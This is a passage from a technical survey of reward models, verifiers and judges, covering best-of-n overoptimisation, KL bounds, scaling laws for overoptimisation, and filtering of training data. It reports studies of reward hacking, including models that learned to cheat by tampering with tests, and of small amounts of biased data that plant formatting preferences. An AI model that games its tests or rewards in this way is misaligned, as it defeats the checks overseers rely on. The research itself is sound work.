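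- Verifiers that used an outdated rule or confused similar features gave many wrong scores but mostly kept the order of the answers. Their policies ended between 0.806 and 0.875.

The harmless cases are unsurprising, because GRPO ignores an error that a whole group shares. To predict the harmful ones, the team used the verifier's selection error s, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They multiplied it by u, the share of training steps in which rewards within a group differed at all, and fitted

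$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u.$$

Damage is the true reward lost compared with training on the exact reward. The coefficient β was 1.81 for verifiers that scored answers too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored them too low. A verifier that scores too high can reward bad behavior, which the policy then learns, while one that scores too low mostly fails to reward good answers.

The team fitted this formula after the original runs, and its coefficients did not carry over to a second implementation. The sufficiency verifier lowered true reward by 0.218 in the original experiments, and lowered it again in all ten further runs, but only by 0.017 to 0.096. Generous verifiers again did more harm for a given selection error. The results support checking the direction of a verifier's errors before training, but not using the formula to predict the size of the loss.

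### Reusing a scorer with a new policy

Those further runs also show that a scorer that was safe with a weak policy may fail when developers keep it for a more capable one. The sufficiency verifier overstated the true reward by 0.14 to 0.31 in every configuration, but the harm depended on the policy. With one version of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the loss was 0.017, too small to distinguish from zero. After more supervised training improved the starting policy at the task, the loss was 0.087.

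Huang and colleagues found that their verifier without fine-tuning accepted 23.6% of the answers made of empty symbols, yet the policy never exploited this during training. They suggest the same explanation, that the policy wasn't strong enough to discover the weakness. If so, the successful run is weak evidence of how a stronger policy would behave with the same verifier.

A new policy can also learn an exploit from an earlier policy's data, though some models do so far more readily than others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the test. Two of the models, both Qwen, began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

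A reward model that trained one policy successfully may fail to train another from scratch. McKinney, Duan and colleagues call this a relearning failure in *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). Preference-based learning usually trains the reward function and the policy together. The researchers took reward functions learned this way in small grid-like worlds and simulated movement tasks, and used them to train new policies. Some of the reward functions failed, and how badly they failed depended on the design of the reward model and on which behaviour its training data covered.

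Joint training can hide such a weakness because new comparisons keep correcting the reward function on the current policy's behaviour. The reward function only needs to be good enough at each stage to train that one policy. A new policy trained on the finished reward function may explore behaviour that the first never tried, with no new comparisons to correct the errors it finds. Llama 2's reward models were also kept up to date with the latest policy through weekly batches of comparisons, so the quality of the final chat model is not evidence that the last reward models could train a different policy without new comparisons. McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a finished reward function directly by training new policies on it.

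## When does picking the best of n answers go wrong?

Best-of-n can go wrong when the reward model overrates an answer and ranks it first. Overrated answers ranked lower do no harm, because the user sees only the top answer. Each extra sample is another chance to draw an overrated answer, but the policy can't learn to produce more of them because best-of-n doesn't change its weights.

Suppose one in 100 of a policy's answers is worthless, yet the reward model scores it above all the others. The chance of drawing at least one such answer in n samples is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 4% at n = 4 and 47% at n = 64. Suppose also that the quality of the other answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model ranks them perfectly. The best of n ordinary answers has an average quality of n/(n + 1), so the answer that best-of-n returns has an average quality of

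$$q(n)=0.99^n\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

| n | Chance of drawing an overrated answer | Average quality of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.52 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 |

Quality peaks at 0.82 when n is 9 or 10. At n = 64, best-of-n is barely better than taking the first answer.

Average pairwise accuracy barely reflects this problem. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one overrated answer and one ordinary one, so the reward model's accuracy is 98%. A second reward model, with no overrated answers, could have lower accuracy but make good picks. Suppose it ranks the better half of the answers perfectly and above the worse half, but orders the worse half at random. A quarter of random pairs fall within the worse half, and it gets half of those wrong, so its accuracy is 87.5%. Yet at n = 64 its picks have an average quality of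 0.98, because the sample almost always includes answers from the better half.

RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-n results when picking among 16 answers, but this may not hold when picking among thousands. A test with many answers per prompt is more likely to include one that the reward model overrates. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted results better when they used more answers per prompt, even with the same total number of answers or the same labelling budget.

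Their finding that accuracy on middling and poor answers best predicted best-of-n results doesn't necessarily contradict the example. They produced their reward models' errors by flipping labels at random, which is unlikely to create a rare kind of answer that always scores highest.

### How far does best-of-n move from the original policy?

Best-of-n multiplies an answer's original probability by nCⁿ⁻¹, where C is the share of the policy's answers that score lower. If no single answer is likely, C is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the KL divergence from the original policy is

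$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives a divergence of about 1.84 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) for n = 16, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. For large n, each doubling adds only about 0.69 nats.

Many papers treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers. Even if best-of-n always returns the better answer, that answer's probability has only doubled, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

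The formula for how far best-of-n shifts the output distribution from the original model's is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest answer is far below 1. This condition plausibly holds for long essays but fails for multiple-choice questions, where the formula overstates the shift.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that best-of-n beats a single draw from the original policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% at n = 16. The reward model that selected the answer also judges this comparison, so a high win rate is almost automatic, and a different judge is needed to establish whether the answers improved. The KL bound doesn't show improvement either, since it is 3.17 nats at n = 64 whether the reward model is excellent or has the flaw in the table.

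### The curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

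With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises initially and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Because divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the decline can be very slow. If quality peaked at n = 64, the gain would return to zero only at about n = 900,000. The sharp fall in the worked example requires an overrated answer that scores higher than all the others.

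Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from selection than a smaller one, but the quality of both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to overoptimise, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. They looked much more alike when the team plotted gold score against the smaller model's score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

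Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, and the reward model then keeps giving longer answers higher scores, even past the point where extra length helps. Wen and colleagues assumed a kind of random noise that can't explain the decline. It makes part of every gain in score illusory, but the rest is real, so stronger selection would always help.

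### What later work confirmed and changed

Direct alignment methods such as DPO have no separate reward model, yet they overoptimise in a similar way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, and this is the shape of the best-of-n formula. The data support a rise and fall in quality, but they don't show that each method needs its own equation.

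Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. True rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

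$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit comes from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of m normally distributed rewards is at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average, so even perfect knowledge of the relevant answers couldn't achieve a larger gain. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises √(log M) by only about 41%.

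The model also suggests that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so the largest useful n grows in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons, pM. The theory doesn't give a value for n, because nobody can measure p directly.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They fitted reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which the average true reward peaked. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

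A line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and the difference was not significant, but √(log M) fit significantly better for the two larger reward models. The pattern also held when the team drew the labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed about a third of the labels.

These results are good evidence that extra data of this kind brings rapidly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the theory behind the formula. The derivation assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset, but all the test answers were new. The team also added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the number and variety of comparisons always increased together. Finally, the bound levels off as K grows but never falls, so it limits the height of the peak but doesn't explain the decline after it.

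### Why more samples eventually hurt

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains the decline through the reward model's average squared error ε² on the policy's own answers. Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, so the average squared error on the answers it returns is at most nε², and the average error is at most √(nε²). Even when ε² is small, the reward model can have a large error on rare answers, and a larger n gives those answers more weight.

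In the worked example, if the overrated answers score 1 instead of 0 and every other score is exact, ε² is 0.01. The bound on the average error is then 0.2 at n = 4 and 0.8 at n = 64. The actual average errors are 0.04 and 0.47.

A larger n also makes it likelier that the sample contains a good answer. How much this helps depends on the coverage of the original policy:

$$\mathcal{C}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

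Here π* is the better policy that best-of-n is trying to match. If π* always gives one particular answer and the original policy gives it 1% of the time, 𝒞 is 100. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall in true reward is at most

$$\frac{\mathcal{C}}{n}+\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}.$$

As n grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases. Choosing n to balance them gives a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in general. The best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times as large.

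Best-of-n matches the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, if no answer is vastly more likely under π* than under the original policy and if developers choose n well. The right n depends on the reward model's error on each prompt, which developers usually don't know.

### Limiting n or softening the choice

The simplest remedy is to stop increasing n at the peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the peak from a set of answers with both reward-model scores and trusted scores. It replaces each reward-model score with its percentile u, so that the average true reward of best-of-n is

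$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du,$$

where r*(u) is the true reward of answers at percentile u. HedgeTune looks for the n at which the slope of f is zero. The trusted scores could come from a judge that is too expensive to run on every answer.

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that f has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, so as n grows, quality could only rise, only fall, or change direction once. But the theorem needs a further condition. Suppose answers have a true reward of 1 between the 50th and 99th percentiles and above the 99.99th, and 0 everywhere else. Best-of-n then averages 0.49 at n = 1, 0.90 at n = 10, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.99 at n = 50,000, so quality rises, falls and rises again. The claim holds if r*(u) also has at most one turning point. Otherwise, a point where the slope is zero may be a minor peak or even a low point, so it is safer to check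 several values of n.

Another remedy is to keep n and soften the choice. Soft best-of-n picks answer i from the sample with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\lambda r_j}}.$$

The choice is random at λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, it depends on the gaps between scores, so a λ tuned for one reward model may not suit another. HedgeTune avoids part of this problem by using percentiles.

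Khalaf and colleagues tested the remedy on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a reward that was accurate except for the top-scoring answers, whose order they reversed. With the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they fitted small reward models to preferences from a larger one. Where true reward rose and then fell with n, a tuned λ kept it at its peak. Where the reward model was wrong from the start, the best λ was 0, which ignores the scores.

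Best-of-Poisson is a version of best-of-n that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and adds one. Its output is very close to that of the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with a gap of at most 0.007 nats at the same average score when scores are percentiles. Developers can therefore use it to preview that policy at different penalty strengths without training. It can overoptimise just as ordinary best-of-n does, so they still have to choose the average number of samples carefully.

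Huang and colleagues' remedy limits how much selection can favour any one answer. Their method, which they call inference-time pessimism, multiplies each answer's original probability by

$$w(y)=\max\!\left\{\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta},\,0\right\}.$$

Here r̂ is the reward model's score, β controls how cautious the method is, and λ(x) is a cut-off that makes the average multiplier 1. Suppose four equally likely answers score 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and β is 0.4. The cut-off is then about 0.27, and the method returns the answers with probabilities of 46%, 33%, 21% and 0%.

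The multiplier can't exceed the difference between the highest possible score and the cut-off, divided by β. If this limit is 5, an overrated answer that makes up 1% of the policy's output can make up at most 5% of what users receive, however many samples the system draws. In ordinary best-of-n, the limit is n.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K with up to 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single answer.

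| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

The remedy clearly helped only with the weakest reward model, which had made best-of-n worse than not selecting. On MATH and on mathematics and chemistry questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, many differences were not significant. The comparison also favours the new method, because the team picked the best β for it but fixed n at 8,192. A well-chosen smaller n might have closed much of the gap. Pessimism makes adding samples safer once developers have set β, but they need some trustworthy scores to set it.

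### How little biased data it takes

Common errors, as well as rare ones, can affect best-of-n. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied reward models that favour bold text and bulleted lists. They removed every preference pair in which an answer used the format under study, which left 71,600 pairs. They then added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had the format, and fitted reward models based on Llama-3-8B. To measure the bias, they used 200 pairs of answers per format that differed only in formatting, so an unbiased model would prefer the formatted version about half the time.

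| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each row combines separate reward models for bold text and for lists. The smallest addition was only about 100 pairs, and 0.7% is about 500 pairs. Public reward models can be just as biased. ArmoRM, for example, scored the bold version higher in 98% of pairs.

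A standard benchmark could easily miss a reward model's strong preference for bold text. In the chat part of the original RewardBench, just 1.4% of pairs have bold text only in the preferred answer, and none have it only in the rejected answer. The preference would therefore barely change a model's accuracy, and might even raise it.

Zhang and colleagues tested best-of-n with a reward model whose training data included 0.7% added bold pairs and 1.4% added list pairs. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text increased from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with a reward model trained without the added pairs, so those pairs explain only part of the increase. The experiment shows that selection amplifies the bias, but not how much worse the answers became, because the researchers measured only formatting.

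PPO training with the same biased reward model amplified the bias further. In a different Llama model, it raised the share of answers with bold text from 0.4% to 22.7%.

Deleting every pair that contained bold text or a list removed 57% of the data and lowered the reward model's accuracy on safety pairs from 83.1% to 75.5%. A better method gave the reward model two outputs during fitting, one for quality and one for formatting, and used only the first afterwards. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, and left safety accuracy almost unchanged at 82.9%.

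### From ranking whole solutions to judging steps

A system can also use scores while it is still writing a solution. In beam search, for example, it extends several partial solutions by a step, scores them, keeps the best few and repeats. Process reward models seem well suited to this because they grade every step, but a model that ranks finished solutions well can still score individual steps wrongly.

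Suppose one four-step solution is correct and another goes wrong at its second step. A process reward model gives the first solution 0.9 for every step and the second 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If developers rank solutions by their lowest step score, best-of-n picks the correct one. But the model is in effect judging final answers, because it gives the low score to step four instead of step two. In a beam search, these scores wouldn't distinguish the solutions until the last step, after most of the computation on the wrong one had already been done.

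A model that is good at locating mistakes can still rank solutions poorly. Suppose it catches every wrong step but also rejects 5% of correct steps at random. It would reject at least one step in 23% of correct five-step solutions and in 64% of correct 20-step solutions. Ranking solutions by their lowest step score would then favour short solutions over equally correct long ones.

A best-of-n test that checks only final answers can hide this difference. A policy sometimes reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a process reward model that correctly marks the fault may then score lower on the test than a more lenient model. Developers who want to use a process reward model for search should therefore also test whether it finds the first wrong step.

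### Scoring unfinished text

Guided decoding applies scores even earlier, to choose the next word or token. Developers would like to reuse an ordinary reward model for this, but it was trained only on pairs of complete answers, so the Bradley–Terry loss does not directly constrain its score for half a sentence. The model may give text a lower score because it stops abruptly, which would favour continuations that look finished too soon.

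Even a perfect reward model for whole answers doesn't directly give the right score for a fragment. To follow the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the system must choose each next token v after the text s so far with probability

$$\pi^*(v\mid x,s)\propto\pi_0(v\mid x,s)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,s,v)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big],$$

where y is a complete answer that begins with s and v. The average covers every way the original policy might finish the answer. As Khalaf and colleagues point out, the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to write just ten more.

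Suppose two next tokens are equally likely under the original policy. After the first, 10% of the completed answers score 3 and the rest score 0. After the second, every answer scores 1. With β = 1, the exponentiated scores average 2.91 after the first token and 2.72 after the second, so the optimal policy gives the first token a slightly higher probability, although its average score is only 0.3. A reward model that scores only the fragment would have to reflect this whole range of endings in its score.

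Best-of-n avoids the problem by scoring only finished answers. A system can also sample several endings for each candidate token and score those, but then it has to generate many answers to write one. Fitting a separate model to predict the value of unfinished text takes less computation. Beirami and colleagues describe a blockwise form of best-of-n that uses such a model to choose among n short continuations at a time. It generally reaches a trade-off between reward and KL divergence similar to that of standard best-of-n, with an n about ten times smaller.

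A blockwise search makes a new selection at each block, however, and the divergences add up. Choosing the best of 16 once moves the policy by at most 1.84 nats, while doing it for each of ten blocks can move it by up to 18.4. A blockwise search with a small n can therefore give a scorer's errors more influence than a single choice with a much larger n.

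## Why can a good ranker be a poor data filter?

Suppose developers have 100 prompts with four answers each and want to keep 100 of the 400 answers as training data. If they keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, as in best-of-n, every prompt stays in the data and the scores determine only which answer is kept for it. If they instead keep the 100 highest-scoring answers in the whole pool, they could end up with all four answers to 25 prompts and none to the other 75, so the scores also determine which tasks the next model is trained on.

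When a filter keeps every answer that scores above a fixed threshold, the reward model's scores determine how many answers are kept as well as which ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds for six reward models on half of the prompts in HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, so that each model would keep 30% of the answers. On HelpSteer2, a similar dataset, the same thresholds kept 46% to 60% of the answers for five of the six models.

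A score threshold can also drop preference pairs whose scores are far apart and keep pairs whose scores are close. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, has a judge rate each answer and keeps a pair only if the preferred answer clears the threshold and the rejected one falls below it. With the threshold of 0.7 in its example configuration, it would drop a pair scored 0.95 and 0.75 but keep one scored 0.71 and 0.69. If the judge scored every answer to one prompt slightly higher, the toolkit could drop all of that prompt's pairs, even though the order of the answers and the gaps between their scores had not changed.

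### Testing a filter by what it keeps

The protocol in *Poolwise* tests these decisions directly. The user supplies a pool of answers, each with a score and an independent quality label, and the number to keep. The protocol then reports the average quality of the answers the scorer would keep and, separately, the scorer's pairwise accuracy within prompts.

The main test used 378 HelpSteer prompts with four answers each. One annotator had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping 30% of the pool leaves 454 answers, which would average 2.83 if chosen at random and 3.73 if chosen by the ratings themselves. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters selected sets that averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, or 41% to 56% of the possible improvement over random selection. All six models were useful filters, even though three were fitted only to pairs.

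Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divide the remaining shortfall into allocation headroom and ordering headroom. Allocation headroom is the most a developer could improve on the scorer's selection by changing only how many of each prompt's top-ranked answers to keep. Ordering headroom is the further improvement available if the developer could also ignore the scorer's ranking within each prompt.

In the earlier filtering example, the filter kept prompt B's three answers, which have an average quality of 3. Keeping prompt A's three would have given the highest possible average, 7, so the allocation headroom is 4 and the ordering headroom is 0. If the scorer instead puts A's answers, of quality 8, 7 and 6, in the order 8, 6, 7 and the filter keeps two answers, the best allocation takes the first two from A, with qualities 8 and 6 and an average of 7. The two best answers, with qualities 8 and 7,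 average 7.5, so the ordering headroom is 0.5.

On HelpSteer, the allocation headroom was between 0.36 and 0.48 points for the six models, and the ordering headroom was at most 0.055. Once the allocation was right, even perfect pairwise accuracy could therefore have added very little. But no scorer could have gained all of the allocation headroom, because the best allocation is computed from the annotators' ratings and so partly fits their random errors.

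### Subtracting each prompt's average

Pairwise fitting doesn't determine the overall level of a prompt's scores, so subtracting that level seems like a natural fix. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated this level for each prompt by averaging the scores of 12 extra generated answers. They then subtracted the average from the scores of the prompt's four candidates, which keeps the candidates in the same order. The table shows the effect on the kept set.

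| Reward model | Share of kept answers replaced | Average rating of answers added | Average rating of answers removed | Change in the kept set's average | Allocation headroom before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.333 | 0.425, 0.758 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.264 | 0.449, 0.714 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.148 | 0.476, 0.623 |
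| ArmoRM-8B | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.128 | 0.363, 0.491 |
| URM-8B | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.150 | 0.416, 0.566 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.066 | 0.386, 0.452 |

The change in the average score equals the share of answers replaced times the new answers' average score minus that of the old ones. For the first model, which the Rufus-Air team used for three jobs, this is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31), or −0.33. After the subtraction, its kept set averaged 2.94, not far above the 2.83 expected from random selection.

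Two prompted judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also became worse filters, by 0.098 and 0.215 points respectively. The subtraction clearly lowered quality for four of the six reward models on a set of news summaries and for all six on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check.

This drop in quality shows that the levels, meaning the average scores for each prompt, contained real information. About a quarter of the variance in HelpSteer's human ratings lies between prompts, because some prompts have better answers than others. The reward models' average scores for each prompt correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. Replacing every prompt with the same generic instruction lowered the correlations to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the models needed the real prompt to get the levels right.

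The score levels also contained errors. In HelpSteer2, human ratings hardly differ between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. In one comparison, all 17 reward models and judges scored answers to longer prompts lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings barely differed. A filter that keeps only the top-scoring fraction of the data would therefore tend to remove longer prompts, even when annotators thought the answers were just as good.

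Subtracting only part of the prompt average didn't help. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose the best fraction to subtract on half of the prompts, it was zero in almost every case. Recalibrating the scores in several ways brought no clear improvement either.

A high average rating can also come from choosing easy prompts. The IFEval test had 541 prompts with six answers each, and all six answers passed the checks on 218 prompts. Those prompts supply 1,308 correct answers, more than the 974 that a 30% filter keeps. The filter could therefore reach a perfect pass rate by keeping only answers to prompts that the models already handle every time, and such data might teach the next model very little.

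### Training a reward model on the levels

Developers can also fit the levels from the start. If a prompt has n answers with rewards r_j and human ratings h_j, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j-h_j)^2=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[(r_j-\bar r)-(h_j-\bar h)\big]^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2.$$

The first part measures errors in the differences between answers to the prompt, and the second measures the error in their average level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same reward model on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One used both parts with the correct average ratings, another used both parts with average ratings shuffled between prompts, and the third used only the first part. They trained each version with five random seeds at each of two model sizes and tested the models on 1,123 new prompts.

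| Average ratings used in training | Pairwise accuracy, 0.6 billion parameters | Average rating of kept answers | Pairwise accuracy, 1.7 billion parameters | Average rating of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73.4% | 3.297 | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Shuffled | 73.7% | 3.175 | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| None | 74.2% | 3.202 | 76.1% | 3.226 |

At both model sizes, the version trained without average ratings was the best at ranking answers to the same prompt, but it was a worse filter than the version trained on correct averages. With 1.7 billion parameters, the answers it kept were rated 0.118 points lower than those kept by the version with correct averages (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). Random selection would have given an average rating of 2.85 and perfect selection 3.81, so training on correct averages raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 39% to 52%. At the larger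 size, the version trained on shuffled averages did no better than the one without averages, so the benefit came from the correct levels and not just from an extra term in the loss.

Another experiment used preference pairs from HelpSteer2 to compare a model fitted to the ratings of both answers with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When each model picked the best of four answers to a prompt, the rating-based model's choices were 0.016 points better, well within the margin of error. When each filtered the whole pool, the answers the rating-based model kept were 0.180 points better. A developer who tested the models only on best-of-n would have had little reason to prefer either.

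The differences between ready-made scorers were smaller. Among nine of them, choosing the one that filtered best on half of the prompts gained 0.040 points on the other half, compared with choosing the one with the highest pairwise accuracy. The gain disappeared when the researchers left out 57 prompts whose four answers all had the same rating. Pairwise accuracy ignores such prompts because no answer is better than another, but a filter must still keep or reject them.

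These results measure how people rated the selected answers, and a higher rating doesn't guarantee a better trained model. In a preliminary check, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used DPO to train one copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by scores with the prompt average subtracted. Only 30% of the answers in either set were in both. Judges preferred neither trained model to the other, and each won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the starting model, so training had almost no visible effect. In one version of the test, the judges gave the same verdict in both presentation orders on at most 27% of prompts. We therefore can't tell from this check whether the better filter leads to a better model.

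### Learning levels from users' reactions

Human ratings are expensive, so Peng, Qi and colleagues tried to learn score levels from ordinary conversations (*WILDREWARD*, 2026). They used WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and language models, and had another language model classify each user's reaction to the previous answer from their next message. This gave 186,000 answers with labels from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

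The reward model estimates the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is

$$R=1+P(\text{label}>1)+P(\text{label}>2)+P(\text{label}>3).$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Like regression on ratings, this kind of fitting constrains the levels.

To test whether scores are comparable across prompts, Peng and colleagues took 948 answers to different prompts and measured how often an answer that a user liked scored higher than one that a user disliked. WildReward did much better on this test than several reward models fitted to pairs. On the original RewardBench, which compares answers to the same prompt, the larger of WildReward's two versions scored 86.0 and the best pair-fitted model scored 95.1, so the model that ranked answers better within a prompt again did worse across prompts.

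This test favoured WildReward because the test labels came from the same source and classification method as its training data. In an independent check by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, the answers that WildReward kept from the HelpSteer pool had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of averages for the six other reward models. Users' satisfaction and annotators' ratings may measure somewhat different things, but WildReward's more comparable scores didn't make it a better filter here.

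Users' reactions can also be systematically wrong, because people often complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. Without these corrections, the smaller model's accuracy on pairs where refusal was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. A filter based on the uncorrected model would probably have removed many refusals that developers want to keep.

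### What filtering and training need from a judge

A prompted judge can rate single answers without any fitting, but its ratings aren't necessarily comparable across prompts. Wang and colleagues, whose benchmark for tool-using agents consists of pairs, warn that even strong judges are likely to be fragile when they score one attempt at a time. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) compared judges' ability to rank attempts with their ability to score them individually on a harder task, judging whole software projects that language models had written from a description.

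The judge in this study was an agent that could inspect the project and write and run its own tests before giving an overall score. The study used 104 tasks with up to four solutions each, and measured each solution's "true" quality from 0 to 1 with the original project's test suite.

The team argues that different kinds of training need different strengths from the judge:

- If there are plenty of solutions to choose from, a filter mainly needs to reject bad ones. Losing some good solutions does little harm.
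- If solutions are scarce, the filter must also avoid rejecting good ones, or too little data will remain.
- Reinforcement learning needs a consistent ranking and clear differences between scores. A judge that gives every solution a low score may be right about their faults, but it leaves almost no reward variance for the policy to learn from.

The team gave four language models the same judging instructions. In the table, best-of-n accuracy is how often the judge picked the solution with the highest test score. The rows below it show the average test score of the solutions each judge would keep at different thresholds. The numbers in brackets show how many solutions the judge would keep.

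| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen 3.7 Plus | Qwen 3.6 Plus | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n accuracy | 70.4% | 67.3% | 62.6% | 54.5% |
| Threshold of 7 | 0.572 (198) | 0.550 (220) | 0.535 (225) | 0.548 (212) |
| Threshold of 8 | 0.615 (139) | 0.595 (129) | 0.610 (133) | 0.611 (118) |
| Threshold of 9 | 0.652 (81) | 0.683 (52) | 0.640 (65) | 0.671 (61) |
| Threshold of 10 | 0.721 (30) | 0.795 (19) | 0.753 (20) | 0.719 (18) |

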